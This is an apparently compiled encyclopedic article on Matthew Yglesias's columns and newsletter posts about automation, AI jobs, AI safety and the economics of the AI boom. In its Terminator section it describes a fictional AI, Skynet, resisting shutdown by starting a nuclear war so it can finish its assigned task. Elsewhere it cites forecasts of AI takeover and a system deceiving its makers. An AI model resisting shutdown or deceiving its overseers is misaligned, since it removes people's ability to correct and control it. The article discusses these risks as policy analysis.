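# Matthew Yglesias's Bloomberg Opinion column and his writing on AI

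## The column, its author and his views on automation before ChatGPT

Matthew Yglesias (born 1981) is an American journalist and blogger who writes about politics and economics. He joined the online magazine Slate in 2011 as its business and economics correspondent, and left in 2014 to found the news site Vox with Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell. In November 2020 he quit Vox and started a newsletter, Slow Boring, on the publishing platform Substack. *Matt Yglesias Leaving Vox for Substack*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, included his explanation that being a co-founder conflicted with his wish to be an independent and at times contentious voice. He later became a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. AI has never been his main subject. He came to it as a generalist with a settled view about machines and jobs, and since 2021 he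 has written occasionally about how AI may affect employment, how governments should handle it and whether it could kill everyone.

### The column and the newsletter

The Bloomberg column ran for at least three years, but its exact dates and frequency are unconfirmed. It was running by May 2022, when the website of the Daily Herald in Everett, Washington, reprinted Yglesias's *Biden can do lot of little things to fight inflation* (2022). It was still running in the months before the November 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, two campaigns that Yglesias discussed in *Who can save the Democratic Party?* An undated staff page at The Argument, an online magazine he also writes for, lists him as a Bloomberg columnist. By October 2026 he had published an opinion piece in the New York Times, which the newsletter writer John Ganz criticized in *Through a Glass, Smugly* (2026),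 but this doesn't show that the Bloomberg column had ended.

The 2022 column and two from 2025 each run to roughly 900 or 1,000 words and make one point about politics or economic policy. In *Democrats need more combative centrists*, for instance, Yglesias complained that Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, had no plan for winning a majority there. Tribune Content Agency distributed the columns to other outlets, so people without a Bloomberg subscription could come across them free on a local paper's website.

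People who subscribe to Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter, sign up specifically to read him. It publishes four or more columns a week and a mailbag on Fridays. Free subscribers get one or two articles a week, and much of the rest is for paying subscribers. His wider following includes political professionals, and the newsletter's audience may too. In 2021 his Twitter account was among those that Biden administration staff most commonly followed. Newsletter posts can also run much longer than a newspaper column, which gives him room to revisit his earlier work. In March 2025 he returned to the subject of robots in a Slow Boring post that opens with several paragraphs on an article he had written ten years earlier.

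### Why he thought robots were not taking jobs

That article dates from the long slump after the 2008 financial crisis, when jobs came back slowly and many people blamed machines. Barack Obama told NBC News in 2011 that businesses had learned to get by with far fewer workers, and pointed to ATMs and airport check-in kiosks. Senator Marco Rubio publicly worried about the rise of the machines, and The Atlantic ran a cover story on a world without work. Yglesias replied in *The automation myth* (2015), a feature for Vox, that automation had not sped up, so none of the economy's recent problems came from faster automation.

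His evidence was labor productivity, or output per hour worked, though he often used the looser measure of output per worker. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market?* explains the basic arithmetic. If five people with a machine can do what ten did without one, output per worker doubles, and the same output needs five fewer jobs. Automation that caused mass unemployment would therefore have to produce fast productivity growth. But productivity was growing slowly. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, it had grown about 3 percent a year for a decade from the mid-1990s, then only about 1.2 percent a year.

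Growth in total hours worked roughly equals growth in output minus growth in productivity. When productivity rises 3 percent a year, the economy has to produce and sell 3 percent more each year to keep total hours steady. When productivity rises 1.2 percent, it has to sell only 1.2 percent more. If a country with such slow productivity growth still can't find work for its people, the slump is probably due to a shortfall of aggregate demand, meaning that households, firms and governments together are spending too little to buy what the workforce could make.

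Yglesias also argued that fast automation, if it ever came, would be welcome. Output per worker grew faster between 1948 and 1973 than at any other time on record. Refrigerators replaced milkmen, washing machines replaced full-time servants, and automatic switches replaced telephone operators. Over the same period, the number of people with jobs rose by more than half, and wages grew about 2.2 percentage points faster than inflation in the average year. Working time fell by about 6 percent, from 1,909 hours a year in 1950 to 1,797 in 1973, equivalent to about three extra weeks of vacation. He acknowledged that this sort of change is not painless. His mother was a graphic designer who worked without computers, and desktop publishing software put her out of work in the late 1980s.

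Yglesias thought the real problem was that automation was coming too slowly. He cited a calculation by Obama's economic advisers that the average household would have had $30,000 more a year if productivity had kept growing at its 1948–1973 pace, compared with $9,000 more if inequality had stayed at its 1973 level. Without faster growth, he argued, an aging country would have to cut benefits for the old or raise taxes on the young.

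Yglesias argued that technology seemed to be changing everything because it had changed leisure and the media, and the media talk about themselves a lot. Americans spent about 23 percent of their waking hours watching television, reading or gaming, but those industries employed a far smaller share of the workforce. Food service accounted for about 9 percent of private jobs, and an app that takes orders does little for the person cooking the food. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had another explanation. He said the official productivity measure missed much of what Silicon Valley made because it was based on gross domestic product, the tally of goods and services the economy produces. Yglesias replied that this is what economic productivity means. He seems to be right where jobs are concerned. A free app may please its users without letting any employer do without a worker, and if it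 does save a firm some staff, the gain shows up in that firm's output per worker.

The argument has another weakness, which is that national productivity is an average. Suppose a warehouse installs machines and lets half its workers go, and they find work delivering takeout. Output per worker rises sharply at the warehouse, but more people now work in a job where it is low, so the average may barely move. Yglesias remarked on how many new businesses were apps for having dinner or dry cleaning delivered by car. He took them as a sign of stagnation, and they are, but they would also fit with machines pushing people into worse jobs. That would affect pay, though, and doesn't explain why so many people had no job at all.

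He also noted that weak sales left managers with little money for new equipment. If that is right, the slump partly caused the slow productivity growth, which reflected how much automation firms had bought rather than what the technology could do.

Outside the Beltway's *Matt Yglesias’ Return to His Roots* includes a general complaint from Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, that Yglesias spends far too much time simplifying a messy world into discrete models. The model in this case was simple, and a surge in productivity would have refuted it. The economist Dean Baker (2015) had made a similar argument two months earlier in the Los Angeles Times. In *The Job Killing Robot Myth*, he wrote that robots would take some jobs but that they did not explain the state of the economy.

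Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short notice from a Washington think tank, raised a friendlier objection about the future. It suggested a more careful headline, that robots are not taking your jobs, "at least, not yet". Yglesias had partly allowed for this, writing that a massive leap in productivity was possible someday soon and could allow a retirement age of 62 and vacations as long as Austria's, among other things. But he also wrote that "robots are never going to take all the jobs", and his only reason was that a world without work would be an unrealistically large change. The productivity figures don't support that "never", because they describe only the machines of the time.

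### Demand and the employment figures

Governments can raise demand by running deficits and central banks can raise it by cutting interest rates, but both risk inflation if they overdo it. Yglesias announced in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously* (2025) that he now thought AI might displace workers. In the same post, he blamed the shortfall of demand on policymakers who were averse to inflation and settled for a slow recovery. He also recalled that the Vox feature had blamed fiscal and monetary policy for doing too little, but in the feature he had observed that slow productivity growth coincided with weak demand and high unemployment, without blaming anyone.

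His later defense of the argument rests on the prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. It excludes most students and retirees, so population aging hardly affects it. Unlike the unemployment rate, it also reflects people who have given up looking for work. The rate was nearly 82 percent in spring 2000. It fell to about 78.6 percent in fall 2003, after the dot-com bust, recovered to 80.2 percent by spring 2007 and then dropped to just below 75 percent in the winter of 2009–10. Four years later, in the period when people were blaming ATMs, it had reached only 77.1 percent. By January 2020 it was 80.6 percent. It collapsed in the pandemic and was back up to 80.9 percent by June 2023.

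Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the robot theory. The ATMs and kiosks stayed in place between 2010 and 2020, yet the rate rose by more than five and a half points. If automation had eliminated jobs for good and no others had replaced them, the rate would not have recovered like that. The 2000 peak also supports Yglesias's argument, because it came in the middle of a decade of fast productivity growth. But the drop to 78.6 percent that followed came in the same decade, so rapid productivity growth and falling employment can evidently occur together for a few years.

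The figures are weaker evidence for the claim about policymakers. Yglesias contrasted the slow recovery under Obama with the fast one after 2020, when different officials made different choices, but the two slumps also differed. Many businesses that closed in 2020 reopened and took people back, which is easier than rebuilding after a financial crisis. The 2023 rate was also still about a point below the 2000 rate. He did not explain that gap, which could reflect some slower, structural change.

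The faster recovery also had a drawback. In his May 2022 Bloomberg column, Yglesias wrote that for most of the previous 20 years the country had produced less than it could because demand was too weak, but that this shortfall was now gone and the United States was suffering from too much fiscal stimulus. He bluntly concluded that protecting jobs is bad in an inflationary climate. He criticized a proposed federal rule that would require two-person crews on freight trains. Officials under Obama, when workers were idle, could regard such a rule as useful job creation, but in 2022 it would tie up people whom other employers wanted. The column applies the Vox feature's reasoning, that saving labor is good as long as there is enough demand to employ the people it frees, to a new situation.

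All of this evidence comes from machines that each did one thing. An ATM dispenses cash, and a teller it replaces can move to work that no machine does. The employment figures show that people did find such work in the 2010s, but they can't establish what would happen if a single technology took over many kinds of work at once and could learn new kinds as they appeared. The test he used in 2015 still applies, because mass displacement by AI should produce a surge in output per hour, just as mass displacement by robots would have.

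### First contact with AI safety

Before he wrote that Bloomberg column, Yglesias had heard a quite different argument about AI. He kept hosting The Weeds, Vox's policy podcast, after he left the site, and in March 2021 he invited Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, to make the case for caring about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. That harm went well beyond unemployment. People in this field worry about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity. They often call it existential risk, a wider term that also covers other permanent catastrophes.

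Soon afterward he talked with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, about Karnofsky's own turn toward AI. Yglesias had known him for years and took him very seriously. When he later mentioned that turn, Yglesias linked to a post by Karnofsky on "biological anchors", a way of forecasting when AI might transform the world by comparing the computing power used to train a system with estimates for the human brain.

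This account comes from *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), a Slow Boring post published in September 2026, so Yglesias was recalling events from five years earlier. It shows that he was talking to people in the field well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. How far they had persuaded him in 2021 is less clear. He says only that he began dabbling in the subject while resisting the urge to let it take over his writing.

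The Vox feature did not commit him to dismissing them. Slow productivity growth in 2015 is no evidence about how dangerous a far more capable machine would be, and he could consistently think that computers had done little for the economy and that some later system might be a threat. The tension came from the word "never". He had ruled out a world without work as too large a change to be realistic, while Karnofsky had redirected his career toward the possibility of an even larger change.

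## What he wrote about AI from 2022 to 2024

Yglesias seems to have written little about AI for Bloomberg in these years. No column of his on the subject is easy to find on Bloomberg's site or among the reprints in papers such as the Washington Post and the Japan Times, though there may be one behind a paywall. His remarks on AI come mainly from Slow Boring and mostly concern extinction risk and what governments could do about it, with very little on jobs or growth.

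### Skynet and the case against a ban

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022) defended a comparison that many people in AI safety dislike. Kelsey Piper had reacted very negatively when Yglesias mentioned it to her the year before. Most people associate *The Terminator* with Arnold Schwarzenegger as an android with a shotgun, which is not what the field worries about. Yglesias, who had seen the first two films dozens of times, thought the relevant part happens offscreen, when a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity.

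Yglesias used two versions of the Skynet story to introduce the alignment problem, which he described as designing a superintelligent machine without accidentally unleashing a catastrophe. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that the military trusted Skynet to run its defenses and that it came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy. In the second, Skynet learns so quickly that its operators panic and try to shut it down. It can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. In both versions, Skynet attacks people because of the job its designers gave it, not because they built it to hate people. The job covers more than they intended in the first film, and they get in its way in the second.

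A film can explain a fear without giving anyone a reason to share it, and Yglesias had less to offer on that. He took issue with a BBC article in which a Facebook researcher, Edward Grefenstette, said that the Terminator scenario was not going to happen. Others told the BBC that a program built to play Go is very different from a general intelligence, which Yglesias accepted. The article also pointed out that AI was a long way from controlling a body, which he called a red herring, because a computer can obviously fire a missile. For him the open question was whether a machine could learn at Skynet's explosive rate and become self-aware. (The second condition seems unnecessary. A system can resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task, whether or not it is aware of anything.)

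His evidence was that computers had improved very rapidly before and that AI appeared to be doing the same. A French system had beaten eight world champions at bridge two weeks earlier. In the previous week, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Google had released PaLM, a large language model. He was right about the pace, but he couldn't think of a practical application for PaLM, though he found it very impressive. By the end of the year ChatGPT, which runs on the same kind of model, had given the public many practical uses.

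The more political half of the Slow Boring post is about how to respond to the danger. In the second Terminator film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research program that leads to Skynet, but in the third we learn that she only delayed it. Yglesias found this realistic, because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries compete with one another and none will stop while its rivals carry on. He rejected a legal ban for the same reason, arguing that if Congress outlawed AI research, China would simply take over the lead. He also considered the Turing Police of William Gibson's novels, who enforce a rule against creating general AI, but thought that adopting such a rule would be unilateral disarmament for the United States. That left only the technical problem of working out how to build a safe superintelligent system.

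This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It doesn't rule out an agreement among several countries, or rules well short of a ban, such as compulsory safety tests. One reader bought a subscription to reply that even the technical route was hopeless. The reader wrote that people who think they can program in safety features are fooling themselves, and that Russia and North Korea would never agree to build only harmless robots.

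### A dispute about facts

In the summer of 2022, the philosopher Will MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism, the view that the welfare of people who may live in the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that began by urging people to give more to charity and to compare how much good different charities do. Many of those who worried about AI called themselves longtermists. Yglesias had himself presented their message as a philosophical one about time horizons, but he decided that August, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that this was confusing.

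He began with what the philosophy does imply. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years. Yglesias used a war that kills 99.9 percent of humanity and put the survivors at 70 million, but that death toll would leave only about 8 million, and his figure is closer to what a 99 percent toll would leave. He then imagined that climate change had a 0.001 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that killing half of all people would cut this to 0.0001 percent. He wrote that a certain kind of longtermist would have to approve of the killing.

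Such a conclusion depends heavily on how many people will live in the future. Killing half of humanity would kill about 4 billion people and lower the chance of extinction by nine in a million. If the only aim is to save as many lives as possible on average, the trade is worth making only if the future population is more than about 440 trillion, because nine millionths of that number is about 4 billion. A population that large would require something like humanity settling the galaxy. Yglesias's own figure for the next 10,000 years is far smaller, at hundreds of billions of people.

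Yglesias pointed out that the people worried about AI were not asking anyone to accept this sort of trade. They were claiming that current research had a significant chance of killing everyone within 20 to 40 years. He cited Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 biological anchors report, which Karnofsky had written about, put the likely arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. She had since moved her median estimate to 2040. She also thought that, without specific countermeasures, the research under way at American companies would probably lead to an AI takeover eventually. If this is true, it matters to anyone who expects to be alive then, including someone who cares only about their own family. Yglesias compared it to discovering a malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The discoverer would need to convince people that the parasite was real, and views on charity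 would be irrelevant.

This seems right, and it holds even for much lower odds than Cotra's. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. It is less clear that AI should come ahead of, say, malaria, because nobody knows how much a given sum of money would lower the risk. Yglesias took up the objection that one has to count future people to justify putting extinction risk first. He answered that this kind of ranking is "a little bit fake", because most people quickly run out of useful things to do about AI. He wrote five columns a week, for example, and was willing to write some of them on AI policy, but when he asked people closer to the work for ideas, they mostly had none. He had written more about preventing pandemics, where he had specific measures to recommend. Money didn't seem to be the obstacle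 either, as he had never seen anyone say they were $75 million short of a plan that would probably avert extinction.

That may also explain the lack of Bloomberg columns. A short opinion piece usually needs a recommendation, and in 2022 he had almost none to offer for a problem he thought was serious.

Readers were divided. The blogger Matt Ball, who had recently posted an attack on longtermism, called the piece "interesting and pretty compelling", though he still disagreed with many of the fundamental premises (Ball, 2022, *More Longtermism*). One Slow Boring commenter already found the AI risk columns tedious and repetitive, and compared them to warnings about Zorp the Surveyor, the god whose arrival a doomsday cult awaits in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*. The joke was a fair challenge on Yglesias's own terms, since a skeptic is entitled to ask for evidence in a dispute about facts.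 Yglesias had supplied one researcher's forecast and a reference to recent progress, but no probability of his own.

### Essays and officials

In July 2023 Slow Boring published the results of giving ChatGPT essay assignments from Harvard courses. ChatGPT earned a grade point average of 3.34. A microeconomics teaching assistant gave it an A and praised its attention to detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, was only moderately impressed. He objected in *AI #21* (2023) that Harvard grades are so high that a student with a 3.34 is slacking. He added that the test covered only homework, while colleges usually base most of a grade on other things. But he thought the article ended on the right question, which was whether the skills students learn from such assignments still have any value.

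That question leads fairly directly to jobs, since many graduates write things similar to college essays for a living. But Yglesias did not announce that he had changed his mind about machines and jobs until his March 2025 post.

In May 2024 Yglesias was struck by how little the people around him had noticed about AI. A fellow parent had told him that AI-written high school essays were nothing to worry about while their children were still in school. When someone asked what these parents did for work, Yglesias replied that, broadly speaking, they ran the government of "the mightiest empire in human history". Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *AI #64* (2024), along with a response from Cotra. Six months earlier, she had asked policy specialists in Washington why they were skeptical of AI. Many told her that ChatGPT had no common sense and would give you walking directions to the moon if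 you asked. She said they were often thinking of older and much weaker systems.

These are anecdotes, and the parent may have been joking or tired of the subject. But ChatGPT had been earning passing grades on Harvard essays for almost a year by then, so he was wrong about something anyone could have checked. Cotra's specialists had at least tried to judge the technology, though many had judged an old version.

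### Doomers, optimists and normalizers

Yglesias returned to AI that August in a Slow Boring article, *What the AI debate is really about* (Yglesias, 2024). He said he had spent the past few months reading and talking to people about AI without writing about it, and was increasingly frustrated with how people set "doomers" against "optimists". He argued that both labels are mostly wrong.

Yglesias wrote that few of the people who raise safety concerns about AI say humanity is doomed. He compared AI to electricity. Power generation would cause unacceptable pollution and deaths if governments did not regulate it at all, yet nobody calls people who want utilities regulated "electricity doomers". He wrote that powerful technologies often have large benefits and large dangers, and that the safety argument is that we should not proceed carelessly.

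He thought most people on the other side doubted that AI would become as powerful as the worriers expected, rather than being optimistic about it. He called these doubters normalizers, as distinct from the handful of accelerationists who may sincerely look forward to machines replacing us. Some normalizers think AI is a bubble about to burst, while others like the technology industry and enjoy its latest wave of hype. They include people who worry about racist algorithms, people who hope to get rich from startups, people who think the press is too kind to founders, and people who think it is too harsh. They disagree about almost everything, but they are all skeptical of superintelligence and are having the arguments people already had about crypto and social media.

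This extends his 2022 argument about longtermism. He wrote then that a dispute that looked philosophical was really about facts, and in 2024 he said much the same of one that looked like a matter of temperament. Unlike the old division, the new one explains why people who fear AI might also expect it to be a good investment. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone rates its power higher than an investor who thinks it is the next smartphone. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Yglesias mentioned that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI risk was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia".

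His division, though, mostly leaves out people who expect superintelligence and think it will probably go well. They are neither skeptics nor eager for humanity's replacement, and some of them run AI companies. He also presented his claim that most anti-doomers are really skeptics as an impression, introducing it with "it seems to me".

### How far the electricity comparison goes

The comparison works as a point about labels, because someone can want rules for a technology without expecting it to end in disaster. The comparison is much less useful for deciding what the rules should be.

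Regulators of power plants can measure what comes out of a chimney, estimate how many people it makes ill, set a limit and check later whether fewer people are dying. If the limit is wrong, they can change it. The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so regulators cannot check whether a rule reduces them. If the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to correct a mistake. The economics writer Noah Smith raised the practical difficulty the same year in Noahpinion's *How I would regulate AI*. He thought it very hard to predict which rules will make a technology safer before its harms appear, but very easy to write rules that slow it down. He thought it fairly likely that AI would advance more slowly and still do damage in ways regulators had not anticipated. He approved of the light touch in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, whose main protection against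 existential risk was compulsory safety testing of the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT.

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than coal is. Regulators license reactors partly to prevent meltdowns, which are very rare, and they set standards without waiting for one to happen. But they can work out how a meltdown would start and estimate its likelihood from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that might deceive its makers. The kind of testing Smith favored could supply some of the missing information, and it makes sense even for someone unsure how large the danger is.

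Yglesias also wrote that such technologies can doom us "if, and only if" we proceed in a totally heedless way. The "only if" is too strong for AI. In his *Terminator* post he had said that avoiding disaster would require solving a hard technical problem, and even a careful company can fail to solve one. His other argument from 2022 also weakens the comparison with electricity. He had argued that a country that gave up AI research alone would be disarming, whereas a country that cleans up its power plants pays somewhat more for electricity and gives no rival a decisive weapon. Mild AI rules may escape this objection because they cause little delay. The objection applies more as the rules get stricter, and the comparison with electricity doesn't show how strict they should be.

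People who see AI as a normal technology would also compare it to electricity. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They were answering both doomers and boosters. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and identified the underlying question as whether AI is normal. Yglesias had divided the debate in nearly the same way in 2024. His electricity comparison fits awkwardly with that division, because it uses a normal technology to defend people whose main claim is that AI may not be one.

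## How his view of jobs and growth changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Yglesias wrote that it was time to think seriously about job loss from AI, but he took back nothing he had said about robots. He defended that record at length and admitted that the defense was "throat-clearing" to establish his credentials. He had changed his estimate of what the machines could do, while his economic views remained the same as in 2015.

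His later posts give some idea of why. Driverless taxis were already running in several American cities, and he expected AI to reach white-collar work first. The delivery apps he wrote about in 2015 needed a driver for every order, a need that self-driving cars remove.

### Bank tellers and the timing of forecasts

In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence. Vance said that people in the 1970s predicted ATMs would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today than when the ATM appeared. Yglesias replied in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that the number of tellers kept rising for years, but peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He thought this mostly showed how hard it is to predict when a technology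 will change things, and that the forecasts were not so far off.

In the thirty years before 2007, the forecast that ATMs would reduce the number of bank tellers looked wrong. A machine that makes branches cheaper to run may lead a bank to open more of them, and every branch needs a few people, at least until customers stop visiting. Teller jobs began to fall around the time of the financial crisis and kept falling as people moved their banking to phones. The forecasters may therefore have been right that teller jobs would decline, but something other than the ATM may have caused most of the decline.

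Small changes in employment during a technology's first few years are therefore little evidence of its effect on jobs thirty years on. But a forecast that allows thirty years is hard to prove wrong, and Yglesias rarely dates his forecasts. He did in the same post, where he thought it possible that by 2028 concern about AI would overshadow many of today's crucial issues.

Vance also expected automation to let truck drivers sleep more and spend less time staring at a highway, because they would concentrate on the last mile of delivery. Yglesias saw no technical obstacle to automating the last mile too. He wrote that the promise of self-driving trucks is that they eliminate the drivers' jobs, and that lying to people about it won't help. He added that Vance would mock anyone who defended trade by saying it raises productivity. Moving car-parts production to Mexico made the American car industry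 more productive, but some towns lost their jobs and their whole purpose.

In 2015 Yglesias had given an answer close to Vance's, and had suggested that a leap in productivity could pay for earlier retirement. He still thought so ten years later, but he now worried about the tax system. Payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older people. If wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, those programs run short of money sooner, even though the country is richer. He called this a "dumb, avoidable problem", since Congress could tax other things, such as pollution. He also admitted that he had favored such ideas for ten or fifteen years and that they weren't creative enough.

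He also expected growth to be uneven. When some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, so services that haven't become more productive cost more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Agatha Christie, for example, recalled that when she was young she could not imagine being too poor for servants or rich enough for a car. Yglesias wrote that if AI makes office work cheap but doesn't change construction, building costs could explode. But Baumol's effect depends on builders being able to earn more elsewhere. If AI puts many office workers out of a job, as he also worried it might, some will turn to construction and hold wages down there.

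### Writer's block and DeLong's reply

By early 2026 he had dropped the "never" of 2015. In *We may miss the sweatshops*, published in The Argument, he wrote that the odds of soon reaching a world without work had clearly risen sharply. He worried more about poor countries than about rich ones, which already have taxes and welfare states. Almost every country that industrialized after Britain also started with textiles, relying on cheap labor. If robots can sew more cheaply, poor countries lose that first step, and rich countries lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants. One reader asked what evidence there was that a robot would undercut a garment worker, when all the talk was about text and images. Yglesias had given none, though he presented the article as scenario planning and agreed that full automation was far from certain.

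His forecast for the United States was narrower. In February 2026, he wrote in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* that AI seemed likely to cause a sharp decline in demand for major categories of white-collar work. He drew an analogy with women's careers. Before about 1970, ambitious women had few professional openings outside teaching, so schools could hire many of the ablest at low pay. Schools gradually lost them as other careers opened up. If AI shrinks law and accounting but can't replace a teacher in a classroom, schools might regain some of that talent.

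Yglesias gave up on that idea for an article after two objections. Someone he pitched it to asked whether the same change would make a traditional education less valuable. The chatbot Claude objected that lower pay in the professions would take years to improve the supply of teachers, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Yglesias decided that almost any article about the medium run would have this timing problem.

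In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong wrote that Yglesias didn't know whether AI would level off as one more big invention or explode into superintelligence. The two possibilities called for such different policies that Yglesias didn't know what to recommend. DeLong thought Yglesias had partly believed the hype. The mood reminded DeLong of the crypto boom, though he granted that AI would matter more than crypto.

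DeLong argued mainly from history. He estimated that since about 1875 technology has improved by 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 years. Within each generation, about 80 percent of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, while the other 20 percent becomes at least five times as efficient (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2). This time the upheaval has reached the learned professions, including his own and Yglesias's, which is uncomfortable, but other trades have been through it before.

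DeLong's account is closer to Yglesias's forecast than its tone suggests. If the learned professions belong to the fifth of the economy that is due for upheaval, demand for major kinds of white-collar work may well fall sharply. The two men differ over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Yglesias took seriously the possibility that it would make progress far faster than before. DeLong's history is weak evidence against that, because it includes several accelerations and doesn't rule out another. By his own rough figures, technology improved by 3 percent a century in antiquity, 10 percent in the later Middle Ages, 25 percent after 1600 and 100 percent in the Industrial Revolution. Two percent a year comes to about 600 percent a century.

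DeLong was right, though, when he wrote that it is unhelpful to give up on the next decade's problems because everything might be overthrown. If superintelligence would make school policy irrelevant, that is no reason to prefer one school policy to another, so a columnist can recommend whatever works best if AI levels off. The uncertainty matters only for policies that would do harm if superintelligence arrives. Two months later, Yglesias (2026) made a recommendation that is sensible even if AI stops improving. In *Journalists should use A.I. more*, he suggested that good reporters who struggle with writing feed their notes and interviews to a language model and ask it for story ideas, because newsrooms can no longer afford the editors who used to help them.

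### Whether the economy could survive an AI slowdown

In September 2026 a Slow Boring reader asked whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the AI bubble and crash the economy. Yglesias replied that such fears come from partial equilibrium thinking, which looks at one change while holding the rest of the economy fixed. People see that data centers account for a very large share of recent growth and conclude that growth would be far lower without them. He suspected that this reasoning was behind the Trump administration's decision to present itself as the AI industry's greatest friend.

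The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US gross domestic product in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). In a passage that the blog Climateer Invest (2025) reprinted, he warned against reading this too literally. Without the investment boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so extra growth in other sectors might have replaced about half of what the boom added. If so, the economy would have grown at a little over half its actual rate.

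Suppose a country produces goods and services worth 1,000, including 20 of data-center construction. The next year it produces 1,020, including 35 of data-center construction. Growth is 2 percent, and data centers account for 15 of the extra 20. If data-center construction had stayed at 20, simple subtraction would put output at 1,005 and growth at 0.5 percent. But the electricians, concrete and loans that would have gone into the other 15 would still exist. If other firms used them to build apartments and factories worth 10, output would be 1,015 and growth would be 1.5 percent. If those firms found equally valuable uses for all of them, growth would be 2 percent again.

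Now suppose the boom ends in a crash a year later. Data-center building falls by 25, from 35 to 10, and other firms can put only 10 worth of the idle labor and capital to use within the year. The electricians could still wire apartments, but nobody is ordering any. People whose shares have collapsed also spend 15 less. If nothing else changes, output falls by 30, or about 3 percent, which is a serious recession.

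Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, identified the same two dangers, lower spending by shareholders and lower investment, and noted that some people think fragile finance could amplify them. In the fall of 2025, Yglesias had also called the boom a fragile basis for growth in Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*, though he wrote that much of the money would have gone to other sectors without it. He pointed to circular deals, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's investment in the AI company xAI, which spent the money on Nvidia's chips. He thought that if some of these deals turned out to be scams, a crisis of confidence could follow even if the technology was sound.

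How much other activity would replace AI investment when the boom ends depends partly on how much the boom has displaced. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of GDP. They found that it had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which may have cut non-AI investment by $10 billion. It had also drawn builders away from other projects, because profit margins on data centers are more than twice as high. If the boom has displaced little, few projects are waiting for it to end and demand would fall when it does, which weakens Yglesias's argument. But the same economists thought people also exaggerate how much AI adds to growth, so the fall would be smaller than the subtraction suggests.

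The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would be largely responsible for filling the gap. It could cut interest rates as it did after 2008, though Yglesias thinks it acted too timidly then. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that inflation was 3.7 percent in late 2026, and this could make the Fed slower to act. A gradual slowdown under a treaty would give it more time than a crash would, though share prices could fall on the day governments signed.

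### Jobs and productivity at the end of 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent. It had been 4.4 percent in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment could fall even as employers cut jobs because the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Dean Baker, who had also argued against the robot theory in 2015, noted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. With net immigration near zero, most estimates suggest this pace is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

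Mass displacement would normally raise unemployment, unless the people who lost their jobs stopped looking for new ones. The overall participation rate, 61.8 percent in November, isn't enough to tell whether they did, because unlike the prime-age rate, it also falls when people retire. Less reassuringly, wages rose 3 percent over the year, more slowly than prices, which is hard to reconcile with a serious shortage of workers.

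Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 170 million. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The count may also include layoffs that had other causes. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards pointed out in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that a company with several reasons for cutting staff may name AI because shareholders reward it. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 AI-related cuts in May to 1,265 in October.

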